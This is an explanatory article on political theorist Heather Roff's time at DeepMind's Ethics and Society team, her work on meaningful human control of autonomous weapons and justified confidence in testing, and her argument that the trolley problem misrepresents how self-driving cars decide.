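# Heather Roff at DeepMind: research on AI ethics and society, 2017–2018

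## What was Heather Roff's post at DeepMind, and what did she produce there?

Heather Roff is a political theorist who works on the ethics of war and artificial intelligence. She is known mainly for her research on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated (the definition is disputed). For part of 2017 and 2018, she worked in a research unit called Ethics and Society at DeepMind, Google's London AI company.

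Roff received her doctorate in political science from the University of Colorado Boulder in 2010. Her dissertation became a book on humanitarian intervention, *Global Justice, Kant and the Responsibility to Protect* (2013). In Carnegie Council's podcast interview *AI, Military Ethics, & Being Alchemists of Meaning, avec Heather M. Roff* (2024), she traced her interest in robots to her work on the dissertation, when she had to answer the objection that a state should not send its own soldiers to die in someone else's war. She had just read *Wired for War*, Peter W. Singer's book on military robotics, and thought that the state could send robots instead. She soon decided this was a terrible argument, because the people under attack would conclude that outsiders did not think them worth human lives. But she remained interested in robots, and went on to study how engineers build them, then how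 attackers might break into them, and then the AI that runs them.

Roff also taught at the US Air Force Academy, the University of Waterloo and the University of Denver. From 2015 to 2017 she held concurrent research posts at Oxford and Arizona State University. After DeepMind she moved in 2018 to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a research centre that does much of its work for the US military.

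### The team she joined

DeepMind announced the Ethics and Society team on 3 October 2017. In *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, Legassick and Harding (2017) gave it two aims: to help technologists put ethics into practice, and to help society foresee and steer the effects of AI. The team would do its own interdisciplinary research, fund other people's, and take advice from a group of outside fellows. Verity Harding appears as the team's co-lead in DeepMind's podcast episode *AI for everyone*. The announcement is a short statement of intent that doesn't name Roff or any other research staff.

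Legassick and Harding wrote that DeepMind starts from the premise that all AI applications "should remain under meaningful human control". Meaningful human control is the requirement that people govern a weapon or AI system well enough to direct its use and answer for its effects. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, and Roff had been working on its definition since 2014. There is no evidence that she influenced DeepMind's wording, and the phrase was already in wide use. *AI Researcher Heather Roff* (Kumar, 2016), a profile published a year earlier, reproduced a project summary according to which many governments were demanding such control over weapons. Legassick and Harding left the term undefined and said that its practical meaning needed research.

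The team started work when people who worried about AI tended to belong to one of two camps. According to TNW's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*, which summarises Baird's 2026 article *There's this deep mystery of what, actually, is this thing?*, the "AI safety" camp feared that a future superintelligence would escape human control. The "AI ethics" camp cared about harms that were already happening, such as biased facial recognition. Legassick and Harding took their examples from the ethics side, citing Julia Angwin's study of racism in criminal justice algorithms and work by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo on what AI does to social systems. According to Baird, Iason Gabriel, another political philosopher who joined DeepMind in 2017, was a junior academic at Oxford when a friend urged him to apply.

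Roff is hard to place in either the AI ethics camp or the AI safety camp. The Future of Life Institute, which funds work on large-scale risks from technology, listed her project on autonomous weapons under "AI Safety Research" and recommended $136,918 for it, as Kumar records. In May 2016 she gave a talk on autonomous weapons and superintelligence at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and two months later she had an invitation to AI Now, an initiative on the social and economic effects of AI. Her views are clearer after she left DeepMind. In Carnegie Council's *Making AI Work Ethically Responsibly* (2019), she called it premature to discuss superintelligence or the rights of machines. She first raised the dangers of automated decisions about disability benefits and parole, then those of AI systems that recommend a course of action in war, weapons that keep learning in the field, and any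 use of AI in the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Her impatience with talk of superintelligence puts her closer to the ethics camp, at least by 2019, but a weapon that learns to act outside its limits is also a loss-of-control problem, which was the safety camp's theme.

According to TNW's summary, Gabriel was for a time the only philosopher at a frontier AI lab, which does not fit well with Roff's job. Perhaps this was after Roff had left, or perhaps Baird did not count someone with a doctorate in political science.

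### When she was there

Roff's CV of December 2018 is the best evidence for the post. She gives her title as Senior Research Scientist, her team as "DeepMind Ethics & Society Team", and her dates as 2017–2018, without months.

Other biographies narrow this down a little. In May 2017 she appeared on a podcast, and Technology and Society's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) introduces her with her posts at Arizona State, Oxford, Cambridge and New America, a think tank. Her biography at Aspen Ideas, whose festival invited her to speak at the end of June 2017, still lists her at Oxford and Arizona State but adds that she is working on AI ethics projects for DeepMind. So she was doing some work for the company about three months before it announced the team, but it is unclear what. She also lists an undated research grant from DeepMind, and "projects for" the company could mean research under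 that grant, a consultancy, or the early days of the job itself. *Nukes of Hazard* shows her still lecturing under her Oxford title on 25 September 2017, eight days before the announcement.

By April 2018, the University of Colorado Boulder was introducing her as a conference speaker with the title "Research Scientist, Google DeepMind" and referring to her time at Oxford in the past tense. By December she was at Johns Hopkins. If the Aspen biography was up to date, she held the full post for at least three months and at most about seventeen. My best guess is about a year.

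Roff's job title also varies between sources. Her CV and an undated biography hosted by GovExec, a publisher for US government managers, give "Senior Research Scientist", while another GovExec biography and the Colorado page omit "Senior". The difference is minor. All these biographies probably derive from text Roff supplied, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, but there is no particular reason to doubt them.

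### What she wrote and where she spoke

Roff's CV lists three works dated 2018. One is an article with Chris Jenks on the legal review of new weapons, and another is an article with David Danks on trust in autonomous weapons. The third is "The Folly of Trolleys", a paper on self-driving cars that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published in December 2018. Because academic articles take a long time to appear, she may well have written much of the weapons work before she joined DeepMind.

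Roff also lists a book and eight articles in progress. Six of the articles deal with autonomous weapons or cyber conflict. The other two, "Expected Utilitarianism" and "Artificial Practical Wisdom", deal with the ethics of AI systems in general. These two come closest to the work one would expect from a DeepMind ethicist, and both were still drafts in December 2018.

Nothing on Roff's CV ties any of these publications to DeepMind, so none of them can be identified as DeepMind research on that evidence. The CV lists co-authors and venues but no affiliations, so it does not show which affiliation appears on the two weapons articles.

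The fullest record of Roff's public remarks during these months comes from a panel on 5 April 2018. Brookings' *The Economic, Political, and Security Implications of Technology Transfer* (2018) lists her as an associate fellow at Cambridge, and the moderator, Darrell West, did not mention DeepMind when he introduced her. He asked how governments should control the export of dual-use technology, which has both civil and military uses. Roff thought the existing rules were poorly suited to new technologies. She cited the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement among states on such exports. Three lines in its 198 pages restrict a method of compressing speech to send it over a very slow connection. She said an academic had worked out how to do this about six months earlier and had put the result online for anyone to use. She also warned that a rule against a military algorithm might cover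 the same algorithm running Siri on a phone, and that developing countries would then lose technology they needed.

She then discussed the Pentagon's plan to have a single cloud company hold its data for ten years. Press reports said Amazon was a contender. This raised the question of whether other countries would still want Amazon to hold their data if it also worked for the US military. One could ask the same about Google, DeepMind's owner, but her answer dealt only with Amazon. She was speaking for herself, not for DeepMind.

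The following week she was in Boulder for the Conference on World Affairs (2018), which had scheduled her for three panels: "International Terrorism – The Next Chapter" on 9 April, "Ethics and Forgotten Virtues" on 10 April and "Technology Gone Wild" on 11 April. In their welcome letter, the organisers promised a "Google DeepMind expert", probably Roff, who would show how AI can do good. No recording of the panels seems to be public. Colorado Public Radio's *How Artificial Intelligence Will Take Over Our World*, a short notice from around the time of the conference, reports her view that AI would be everywhere within five years, in health care and in war. It too introduces her by her Cambridge fellowship.

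Roff's CV also lists an invitation to join the delegation of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research at a meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva in April 2018. She may not have gone, since the CV records only the invitation. Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* (2018) reports a side event on autonomous weapons at the UN's Geneva offices on 10 April, the day of her second panel in Boulder. If the main meeting took place that week, she could have attended at most part of it.

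Roff lists the Stockholm security conference of 19–20 September 2018 among her invited talks and interviews, but gives no title. SIPRI's *2018 Stockholm Security Conference* describes an invitation-only event on how emerging technologies combine to create new risks. According to SIPRI's photo captions, the conference included a session on AI and robotics. SIPRI later made a series of films from interviews with experts at the conference. Roff's name appears in neither the captions nor the announcement of the films. It is also unclear whether she still worked for DeepMind by then.

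| Date | Work or appearance | Affiliation given | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | Podcast on autonomous weapons | Arizona State, Oxford, Cambridge, New America | Technology and Society |
| June–July 2017 | Aspen Ideas Festival (invited) | The same four, plus projects for DeepMind | Aspen Ideas |
| 25 September 2017 | Lecture on nuclear weapons and new technology, Cambridge | Oxford | Roff |
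| 5 April 2018 | Panel on technology transfer, Washington | Cambridge | Brookings |
| 9–11 April 2018 | Three panels, Conference on World Affairs, Boulder | DeepMind, Cambridge, New America | University of Colorado Boulder |
| April 2018 | UN meeting on autonomous weapons, Geneva (invited) | Delegation of the UN disarmament institute | Roff |
| 19–20 September 2018 | Stockholm security conference | None listed | Roff |
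| 2018 | Article with Danks, *Journal of Military Ethics* | None listed | Roff |
| 2018 (forthcoming) | Article with Jenks, *SMU Law Review* | None listed | Roff |
| December 2018 | "The Folly of Trolleys" | None listed; Brookings published it | Roff |
| December 2018 | Eight draft articles and a draft book | None listed | Roff |
| October 2019 | Podcast on the responsible use of AI | Johns Hopkins, Brookings, Cambridge | Carnegie Council |

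Only one row names DeepMind as her employer. She held several fellowships at once, so organisers could choose whichever suited the event. Readers of only the Brookings billing or the Colorado Public Radio notice would not have learned that she worked for an AI company. An ethicist in such a post may spend much of the week advising research teams or commenting on projects, but outsiders cannot tell whether Roff did this, what she advised, or whether anyone took the advice.

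### Reinforcement learning

"The Folly of Trolleys" and "Expected Utilitarianism" both draw on reinforcement learning, the technique behind many of DeepMind's game-playing systems. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. After each action it receives a number, the reward, for the immediate result. The rule by which it chooses an action in each situation is called its policy. Because a move with a low reward now may lead to better ones later, many systems also learn a value function, which estimates the total future reward to expect from a given situation. Suppose the designer of a maze sets a reward of 10 for the move that reaches the exit and −1 for every other move, and discounts the future so that a reward one step later counts for nine-tenths as much. One move from the exit, the value is 10. Two moves away it is −1 +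 0.9 × 10 = 8, and three moves away it is −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2. The system learns these values from experience. It starts with arbitrary estimates, explores the maze, and corrects each estimate based on what comes next, until it can find the way out by always choosing the move with the highest total of immediate reward and discounted future value.

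## How did her work on autonomous weapons shape her views on governing AI?

Roff had developed her account of human control by the end of 2016, before she joined DeepMind, and most of her later writing about AI in general extends it. She treats a weapon as a tool and holds that people must set its limits and test it in advance, and that specific people must answer for what it does. After she left DeepMind, she applied the same reasoning to AI systems unrelated to war.

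### Meaningful human control

Richard Moyes, who runs the British disarmament group Article 36, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. In a 2024 essay, *Magnifying human confusion*, for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff recalls that Moyes privately called it a "political concept", meant to get states talking about a ban. He left the phrase mostly undefined, and in 2014 she began working with him to define it.

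Roff and Moyes (2016) wrote *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* as a briefing paper for delegates to the UN's talks on autonomous weapons in April 2016. They started from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control at all, and that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer tells them to, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control. Control therefore needs predictable, reliable technology whose workings the user can inspect. The user must also know the aim, the technology and the setting, and have a chance to act in time. Someone must be accountable for the outcome.

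Roff and Moyes divided these duties by when they apply. Before a war, designers and military buyers have to build control into weapons. This stage includes testing and the legal review of new weapons that Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires. Because a weapon may behave predictably in one setting but not another, each one should come with guidance on where commanders may use it.

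During the war, the commander must weigh a weapon's expected effects against the risk of unwanted harm. Those effects become harder to predict as the weapon covers a larger area, operates in more complex surroundings and stays active for longer. Roff and Moyes therefore called for human control over each attack. In their view, an order to carry out a campaign is not enough, and a weapon may move from one attack to the next only if a person orders it to. They based this on Article 57 of the same protocol, which requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions to protect civilians. If an army could call a month of strikes across a region one "attack", nobody would have to judge any particular strike. But Roff and Moyes admitted that the law does not settle in practice where one attack ends, and a single attack can involve several targets.

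After something goes wrong, there must be a way to hold people accountable and provide a remedy. Roff compared advanced weapons to the marine mammals that navies use to find mines. A commander who fails to train or care for the animal properly may be guilty of dereliction of duty, and the same could apply to a commander who misuses a weapon. Other writers thought nobody could be held responsible in a way that matched the possible harm.

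The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* points out that the directive leaves open what "appropriate" means. In a second paper for UN delegates, written in December 2016, Roff concluded that this standard and meaningful human control require essentially the same thing. The Pentagon's law of war manual, for example, places legal duties on people and not on weapons. In her 2024 interview with Carnegie Council, she described the American standard as narrower. It covers whether the engineering was right and whether the operator used the system correctly in the moment, while meaningful human control also covers the wider institutions before and after.

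She reconciled the two standards in a way that was still quite restrictive. According to Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (2016), a summary of the December paper, she thought weapons that can learn would be unacceptable because commanders would struggle to know their likely effects.

Roff insists that meaningful human control never required a "human in the loop", which usually means a person taking part in each decision to fire. She already thought the phrase unhelpful in 2016, when she told Kumar that nobody expects an autonomous plane to leave its hangar and go to war on its own. A person will always make the decision to use these systems, so we learn little from knowing that a person is involved somewhere. In her 2024 essay she adds that nobody has ever had physical control over a weapon after releasing it, whether a sling or a nuclear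 missile. A rule that someone must push a button could also favour an unguided mortar over a more accurate autonomous weapon. She would rather ask about the operator's needs and limits, such as how many alerts they can handle and how long they can pay attention.

Roff is right that the 2016 paper contains no rule about pulling triggers, but it requires a human order and a human legal judgment for every attack, which many people would call a human in the loop. The dispute is partly about words and partly about how much a single order can cover. People who work on military practice have also criticized the term "meaningful human control" as vague. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* argues that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice", and that it is neither the only nor necessarily the best way to describe the human role.

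### The tanks example

In 2019, by then at Johns Hopkins, Roff gave Carnegie Council an example of an autonomous weapon she could accept. A commander has good intelligence that tanks are in a certain area. She marks out the area by latitude and longitude, judges whether the likely harm to civilians would be out of proportion to the military gain, and takes precautions to reduce that harm. She then sends a weapon that attacks only tanks. Competent authorities have already reviewed it, and testers have measured how well it recognises its targets. Once there, the weapon finds and attacks the tanks without further human approval. Roff thought such weapons, properly tested, might even reduce civilian casualties.

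Roff chose tanks because a machine can recognise them. It might also recognise a rifle, or work out where a shot came from, but it can't tell who is a combatant, because that depends on hostile intent, which people can show in countless ways.

The marked area matters as much as the system's ability to recognize targets. Roff mentions a system that identifies a tank correctly with 95% confidence. Suppose it detects 95% of tanks but also mistakes 5% of other vehicles for tanks. In an area with 20 tanks and 200 other vehicles, it would attack 19 tanks and 10 other vehicles, so about a third of its targets would be wrong. If the area contained only tanks, it would make no such mistakes. Civilians' safety therefore depends heavily on the commander's knowledge of the area, which goes out of date.

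The example is incomplete because Roff doesn't say how large the area may be or how long the weapon may search it. A one-hour strike on a column of tanks looks like a single attack. If the weapon patrols a province for a week, it is probably moving from one attack to another, which requires a new order under the 2016 paper. By 2024 she thought the right questions were about limits on distance and time, and about how much the situation may change after the launch of a weapon that nobody can recall.

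Her view of weapons that learn had become more precise since 2016. In the 2019 interview she objected to systems that keep learning in the field, especially if they meet other learning systems and pick up behaviour that nobody notices until too late. But she accepted that engineers could train a system and then freeze it, so that they deploy the same system they tested.

### From trust to confidence

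Testing also underlies Roff's work with David Danks, a philosopher and psychologist then at Carnegie Mellon University. Their article, *Trust but Verify* (Roff and Danks, 2018), appeared in a journal issue dated 2 January 2018, probably while she was at DeepMind. It distinguished trust based only on predictability and reliability from the fuller trust that people place in one another. The first kind suits any artefact, including a bridge or a rifle.

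Autonomous weapons are a harder case. In slides on the same argument, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Roff and Danks considered machines that select targets, respond to changes in context and make plans beyond their immediate goal. They thought such weapons would probably arrive in the near future. If the machine makes a new plan for a new situation, a soldier can't simply rely on its past performance, and doesn't know it the way one knows a comrade. Roff and Danks treated planning as separate from learning, so the problem would remain even if the system stopped learning before deployment. The slides list Roff's affiliations as Arizona State, Oxford and New America.

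In 2019 Roff said that the fuller kind of trust would probably require people to have a theory of how the machine's mind works, and she was very sceptical that this would happen. By 2024 she wanted to drop the word "trust" altogether. She argued that people don't have a relationship with a weapon, and that trust spreads too easily from one party to another. People trust a friend of a friend, and similarly they trust a product because a big company with clever engineers made it.

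She prefers "confidence", or "justified confidence", because testers can measure it. If a system passes 300 independent trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than about 1% of the time. This is much more useful than calling the system trustworthy, but it applies only to the conditions of the trials. Roff's own example is a machine trained in Mountain View, California, and then sent to a jungle, where its sensors pick up things it has never encountered. She also doubts that the Pentagon has enough qualified people to do the testing, let alone to maintain and retest these machines at the front.

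### Tools and moral agents

Roff made the general version of her argument in *Artificial Intelligence: Power to the People* (2019), an essay published in *Ethics & International Affairs* after she left DeepMind. "Math does not morals make," she wrote. An AI system learns from data about how the world is, and according to the philosopher David Hume, such facts cannot by themselves tell us how the world ought to be. Roff concludes that no AI system can work out what is morally right from its data. In her view, an AI system will never be a moral agent and cannot have rights or duties, so the people who design and use it remain responsible. In the interview that followed, she compared holding the system responsible to putting a robot vacuum cleaner on trial for murder because it had sucked up her cat.

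Roff said a representative sample of how Americans treat minorities could be "terrible from a moral standpoint", so AI designers may have to bias the data deliberately to get fair behaviour. Someone also has to choose the measurements that stand for "fairness" or "justice", and each choice favours some values over others. She wanted people from other disciplines to help make these choices, because computer scientists have no general theory for weighing values.

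Mathias Risse, a philosopher at Harvard, takes nearly the opposite view of machine agency. In *The Future Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Humans and Human Rights* (2019), written for the same collection, he and Steven Livingston asked what people and superintelligent machines would owe each other. In Carnegie Council's *AI & Human Rights* (2019), Risse distinguished an "explicit" ethical agent, which behaves just like a human one, from a "full" ethical agent, which also has features such as consciousness and free will. He saw no reason to think machines could not become full agents. If minds arise from matter, engineers may one day build the right kind of matter. If minds are something separate, we don't know how people come to have them, so we can't say machines won't.

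Risse also mentioned the argument that people who deny respect to a sufficiently human-like machine are "carbon chauvinists", though he presented it as one of several views, and a radical one. When the interviewer put the phrase to Roff two months later, she said she wasn't claiming any magic quality for humans. She objected that people were ascribing to "really dumb computational systems" a quality they don't understand even in themselves. In her view, if a machine ever did have moral agency, it would probably look so different from ours that nobody could detect it.

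Risse shows at most that machine agency is possible, and Roff's arguments don't fully support her "never." People also learn from experience, so Hume's point would count against human moral agency too, unless people get their values from somewhere else. Being a moral agent also doesn't require getting morality right. Roff's evidence about brittle systems is dated, because AI is far more capable now than in 2019.

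But her practical conclusion would hold even if a machine could become a moral agent. Military law already holds commanders responsible for crimes they order, and for some that they fail to prevent, even though their soldiers are moral agents. The person who sent such a machine into battle would likewise still be responsible.

### AI beyond weapons

Roff's first work on the risks of AI in general came out while she was probably still at DeepMind. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) lists her twelfth of 26 authors, with the affiliations Oxford, Arizona State and New America. According to a note in the University of Cambridge's copy, the order reflects contribution, so hers ranked near the middle. Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, writes that the report grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford and months of further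 research, which may explain the older affiliations. The report covers how to forecast, prevent and mitigate harmful uses of AI, but there is no way to tell which parts she wrote.

In May 2019, after her time at DeepMind, Roff argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which introduced her as a Cambridge researcher, that countries competing over AI are not in an arms race. *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution* (Mecklin, 2019) quotes her as saying that the competition runs through research and business "in all sectors of multiple economies". She warned that describing it in military terms could lead governments to adopt policies that make conflict more likely. The think tank CNAS (2021) cited her and agreed that the label is wrong, but warned that military competition over AI is still dangerous because a country that believes it is in a race may cut corners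 on testing. Roff made a similar point in 2024, saying that the thought "If I don't do it, someone else will" can justify anything, and that nobody who reasons this way is really committed to responsible AI.

In 2019 she favored bottom-up governance, in which states and companies would agree on principles, engineering bodies would write standards, and international law might come later. She thought hard rules were impossible for the time being, partly because people couldn't agree on what counted as AI.

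Roff worked on such principles for the Pentagon as the special governmental expert on a project of the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense. In 2024 she described herself as the primary author of the resulting AI ethics principles, though hundreds of people took part. The defence secretary, Mark Esper, signed the five principles into effect in February 2020, well after she had left DeepMind, but she remembered the project as taking "a couple of years", so it may have begun before she left. The principles are that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Apart from "equitable", they closely resemble the elements of control that she and Moyes had listed in 2016. A supporting document, which she estimated at 70 to 90 pages, deals at length with testing.

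Elke Schwarz objects to this general approach in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026). Schwarz thinks that work on "responsible AI" is largely about how to make a system comply with the law, and that militaries can do everything the law requires and still act wrongly. The objection has some force against Roff's framework, because her procedures can establish who is accountable for an attack but not whether anyone should have ordered it.

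### A treaty, language models and Google

By 2024 Roff doubted that a treaty banning autonomous weapons would work. Her main example was the Allied defence against German V-1 flying bombs in 1944. Radar tracked the bomb, a computer calculated where to aim, and a fuse set off the shell when it came close enough. People switched on the equipment and loaded the gun, but the rest was automatic. She argued that a ban on every weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself would also cover missile defence, so no state would sign it. If the treaty exempted existing weapons, its drafters would have to explain how new ones differ. She also expected that most signatories would be states without such weapons, as with the treaty banning nuclear weapons. She thought agreements between like-minded states to share information and build confidence were more realistic, though she said she was undecided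 about much of this.

Supporters of binding rules had already answered some of this before she raised it. Human Rights Watch (2016) wanted a ban on weapons that select and engage targets "without meaningful human control over individual attacks". Such a ban depends on how people use a weapon as well as on its parts, so it might still allow a gun crew to defend a known stretch of sky. Human Rights Watch and IHRC also objected, in their April 2016 memorandum *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, to giving machines the power to make life-and-death decisions. Better accuracy would not resolve that objection. DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman signed an open letter asking the UN for a ban, according to Increment's interview with Danks, *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, though his signature doesn't establish a company position.

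In 2024, Roff also asked why existing law and weapon reviews were not enough. She and Moyes had given a good answer in 2016, when they wrote that "simply asserting a need for legal compliance is not enough" because armies could stretch terms such as "attack" until human judgment meant very little. That is a reason to write down the requirement for human judgment, though it doesn't show that states would obey it.

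In November 2026 governments at the UN decided to begin drafting rules on autonomous weapons. That is more progress than Roff saw in 2024, when she complained that the talks had kept returning to the same issues for a decade. But the decision doesn't settle whether the rules would be a binding treaty, what they would prohibit, or whether the states that own these weapons would accept them.

Roff was also sceptical in 2024 about giving language models to the military. She told Carnegie Council that a model that makes things up might help with memos if someone checks them, but she could not see the case for using it in operations. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the strength of this objection now depends on the task and the error rate. She also worried that officials without technical knowledge may believe what companies promise, spend heavily, and then find it hard to withdraw.

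In a note to her 2019 essay, Roff cited the protests by Google and Microsoft employees against military work as an example of the power that technical experts hold. Google's staff had forced it to give up future work on Project Maven, which used AI to process drone video. Google also pledged in 2018 not to build AI weapons, but it removed the pledge in 2025. In 2024 Roff said that engineers at the big technology companies didn't want to work on military projects but that their leaders definitely wanted the contracts.

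## Why did she reject the trolley problem as a guide to self-driving cars?

In *The folly of trolleys*, Roff (2018) argued that the trolley problem misrepresents how self-driving cars make choices and distracts people from more important design decisions. Brookings published the paper on 17 December 2018, when she was already at Johns Hopkins, and listed her as one of its nonresident fellows. But she probably wrote most of it while at DeepMind. She gives access dates for twelve online sources, ten between 12 and 18 January 2018 and two in late 2017. She cites nothing published in 2018 and doesn't mention the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona that March. According to Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, this was the first time a self-driving car had struck and killed a pedestrian, so a paper drafted later would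 probably have discussed it.

Three of the people she thanks worked at DeepMind. Sean Legassick headed the eight-person Ethics and Society team with Verity Harding, according to SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017). Iason Gabriel had been at the company since 2017, according to TNW. Raia Hadsell was a senior research scientist working on robotics and reinforcement learning, according to the Google Cloud Podcast (2018). Their feedback doesn't make the paper DeepMind's view, and Brookings states that its publications represent only their authors' views.

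### From trolleys to probabilities

In the case Roff calls Switch, a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless an observer diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Bridge, the observer can save the five only by pushing a large person off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most philosophers think it is permissible to divert the trolley, and most laypeople think it is wrong to push the person, though each act kills one to save five. The trolley problem is to explain why people judge the two acts differently. Basl and Behrends give a version for cars in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*. A group of pedestrians runs into the road, and the car can avoid them only by turning and killing someone on the pavement.

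Roff thought a self-driving car would most likely use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of making a series of decisions when the true situation, called the state, is only partly known. The state might include, for example, whether a pedestrian is standing behind a parked van. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. The car can't see the state directly, so it uses observations from its sensors, which may be late, blocked or wrong, to compute a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. The car updates this belief with each new observation, so it doesn't have to store its whole history. Rewards and penalties work as they did in the maze, but because the car doesn't know the state, its policy assigns an action to each belief. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward over time.

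Roff's own example is a tired academic with a paper to finish. A nap is immediately rewarding, but the academic may oversleep or wake up feeling worse. If she drinks a coffee, finishes the paper and goes to bed early, she gets more sleep in total.

A simplified driving example, which is not Roff's, shows where the moral choice comes in. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a pedestrian is in the road ahead. The car's sensor fires 80% of the time if someone is there and 20% of the time if nobody is. After it fires, the car's belief that there is a pedestrian is

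(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%.

Suppose also that a collision has a penalty of 100, and that the car will hit anyone who is there unless it brakes. Driving on then has an expected penalty of 31. Braking has a penalty too, for discomfort and the risk that another car runs into the back. If the engineers set that penalty at 10, the car brakes, but if they set it at 40, the car drives on. The sensor and the probabilities are the same in both cases, so the engineers make the moral choice when they set the penalties.

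The next reading may change the decision. If the sensor fires again, and its errors are independent, the belief rises to 64% and the car brakes even at a penalty of 40. If the sensor doesn't fire, the belief falls back to 10%. A full POMDP would also include the benefit of slowing down slightly to get another reading.

Roff cites a real system built on this model. In *MPDM*, Cunningham, Galceran and colleagues had a car choose among a few ready-made behaviours, such as staying in its lane or changing lanes. For each behaviour, the software simulated the next ten seconds, including how other drivers would react, and computed a weighted score from measures such as distance to the goal, choice of lane and how sharply the car turned. The team tuned the weights by experiment. In 14 trials on a test track, the car overtook a slower vehicle.

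This system fits only part of Roff's account. Cunningham and colleagues started from a POMDP but simplified it heavily, because general methods of solving one took hours even on very small problems. They also wrote the behaviours by hand, whereas Roff describes a car that learns from rewards. The scoring was too slow for sudden emergencies, so they designed every behaviour to be safe on its own. The weighted score might therefore have had no influence in a trolley-like emergency.

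### Her case against trolleys

Roff concluded that a verdict about the trolley problem can't simply be applied to self-driving cars. The person in a trolley case makes one choice and knows exactly what will follow, whereas a car makes a series of choices that each only change the odds of what happens.

Uncertainty alone doesn't make the trolley problem a poor guide to self-driving cars. Basl and Behrends point out that a philosopher can write a case in which the switch has only an 80% chance of working. Trying to divert the trolley would then lead to 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 expected deaths instead of five, and one could still ask whether doing so is right. Roff's point about sequence is stronger. By the time a car has to hit someone, it has already chosen its speed, its lane and its distance from the car in front, and a different choice might have prevented the emergency. She cites the philosopher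 Allen Wood's observation that hardly anyone would face a trolley case if trolleys were safer, passers-by couldn't reach the switches and signs kept people off the tracks.

Roff next argued that a learning system would have to practise on hundreds or thousands of trolley cases. (She mentions researchers at Carnegie Mellon who let a drone crash 11,500 times to teach it to navigate.) Someone would also have to specify in advance which outcome was right, but philosophers have not agreed on a moral code in more than 2,000 years. A survey can't settle this, since it shows what people believe and not whether they are correct. She therefore rejected the premise of the Moral Machine, an MIT website where visitors choose whom a self-driving car should hit. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) made a similar objection to using such dilemmas to check a machine's decisions.

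She added that people's choices are inconsistent, and cited the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of these people also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Nobody who maximises expected utility can have both preferences, because the second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million taken away from each. This is a weak argument about ethics, since it concerns gambles for money. Nyholm describes more relevant evidence that the Moral Machine researchers had found. People want other people's cars to minimise total harm, but their own car to protect its passengers.

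Roff is right that training can't discover the correct moral answer, but the everyday trade-offs she would rather discuss have the same problem. Engineers have to choose how much discomfort a passenger should accept to make a crash slightly less likely, although there is no agreed figure.

Her remaining argument was that the car is not a moral agent. Unlike the observer at the switch, it is not self-aware, does not understand moral concepts and cannot weigh conflicting obligations. Roff thought it absurd to give the car a duty not to kill, but reasonable to question the engineers who chose its objectives. Yet she also wrote that people have at best "mediated and distanced (if any) responsibility" for how a learning system behaves on the road. That is hard to reconcile with her work on weapons, in which she insisted that specific people answer for what a machine does. Patrick Lin, a philosopher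 she quotes, concluded instead that because programmers have time to think, they bear more responsibility for a bad outcome than a driver who has to react in an instant. Lin's argument seems stronger to me.

Roff also suggested that the problem disappears once we pick a moral theory. An act utilitarian, who wants the most total well-being, saves the five, and a theory on which killing is always wrong forbids killing one person, however many others that would save. But picking a theory does not always settle the question, because someone who believes in rights still has to work out whether a car may swerve into one person to avoid five. As Nyholm notes, the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson used trolley cases to illustrate distinctions that matter to people who are not utilitarians.

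### The questions she put first

Roff wanted to know how safe self-driving cars should be and what else they would change. She cited figures of more than 5.5 million crashes and 30,000 deaths a year in the United States, with alcohol, distraction, drugs or fatigue involved in over 40% of fatal crashes. From this she calculated that self-driving cars could prevent at least 12,000 deaths a year. The estimate assumes that they would prevent every death in those crashes and cause no new ones. It also doesn't establish how safe a car must be before it may be sold. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan's *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* quotes the German ethics code, which allows licensing only if the system promises at least some reduction in harm.

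Some of a self-driving car's objectives also conflict, such as saving energy and keeping passengers comfortable. Engineers need a method for trading one against the other, and Roff argued that even the choice of mathematics favours some behaviours over others. She wanted engineers to make these choices openly, with help from the humanities, social sciences and policy.

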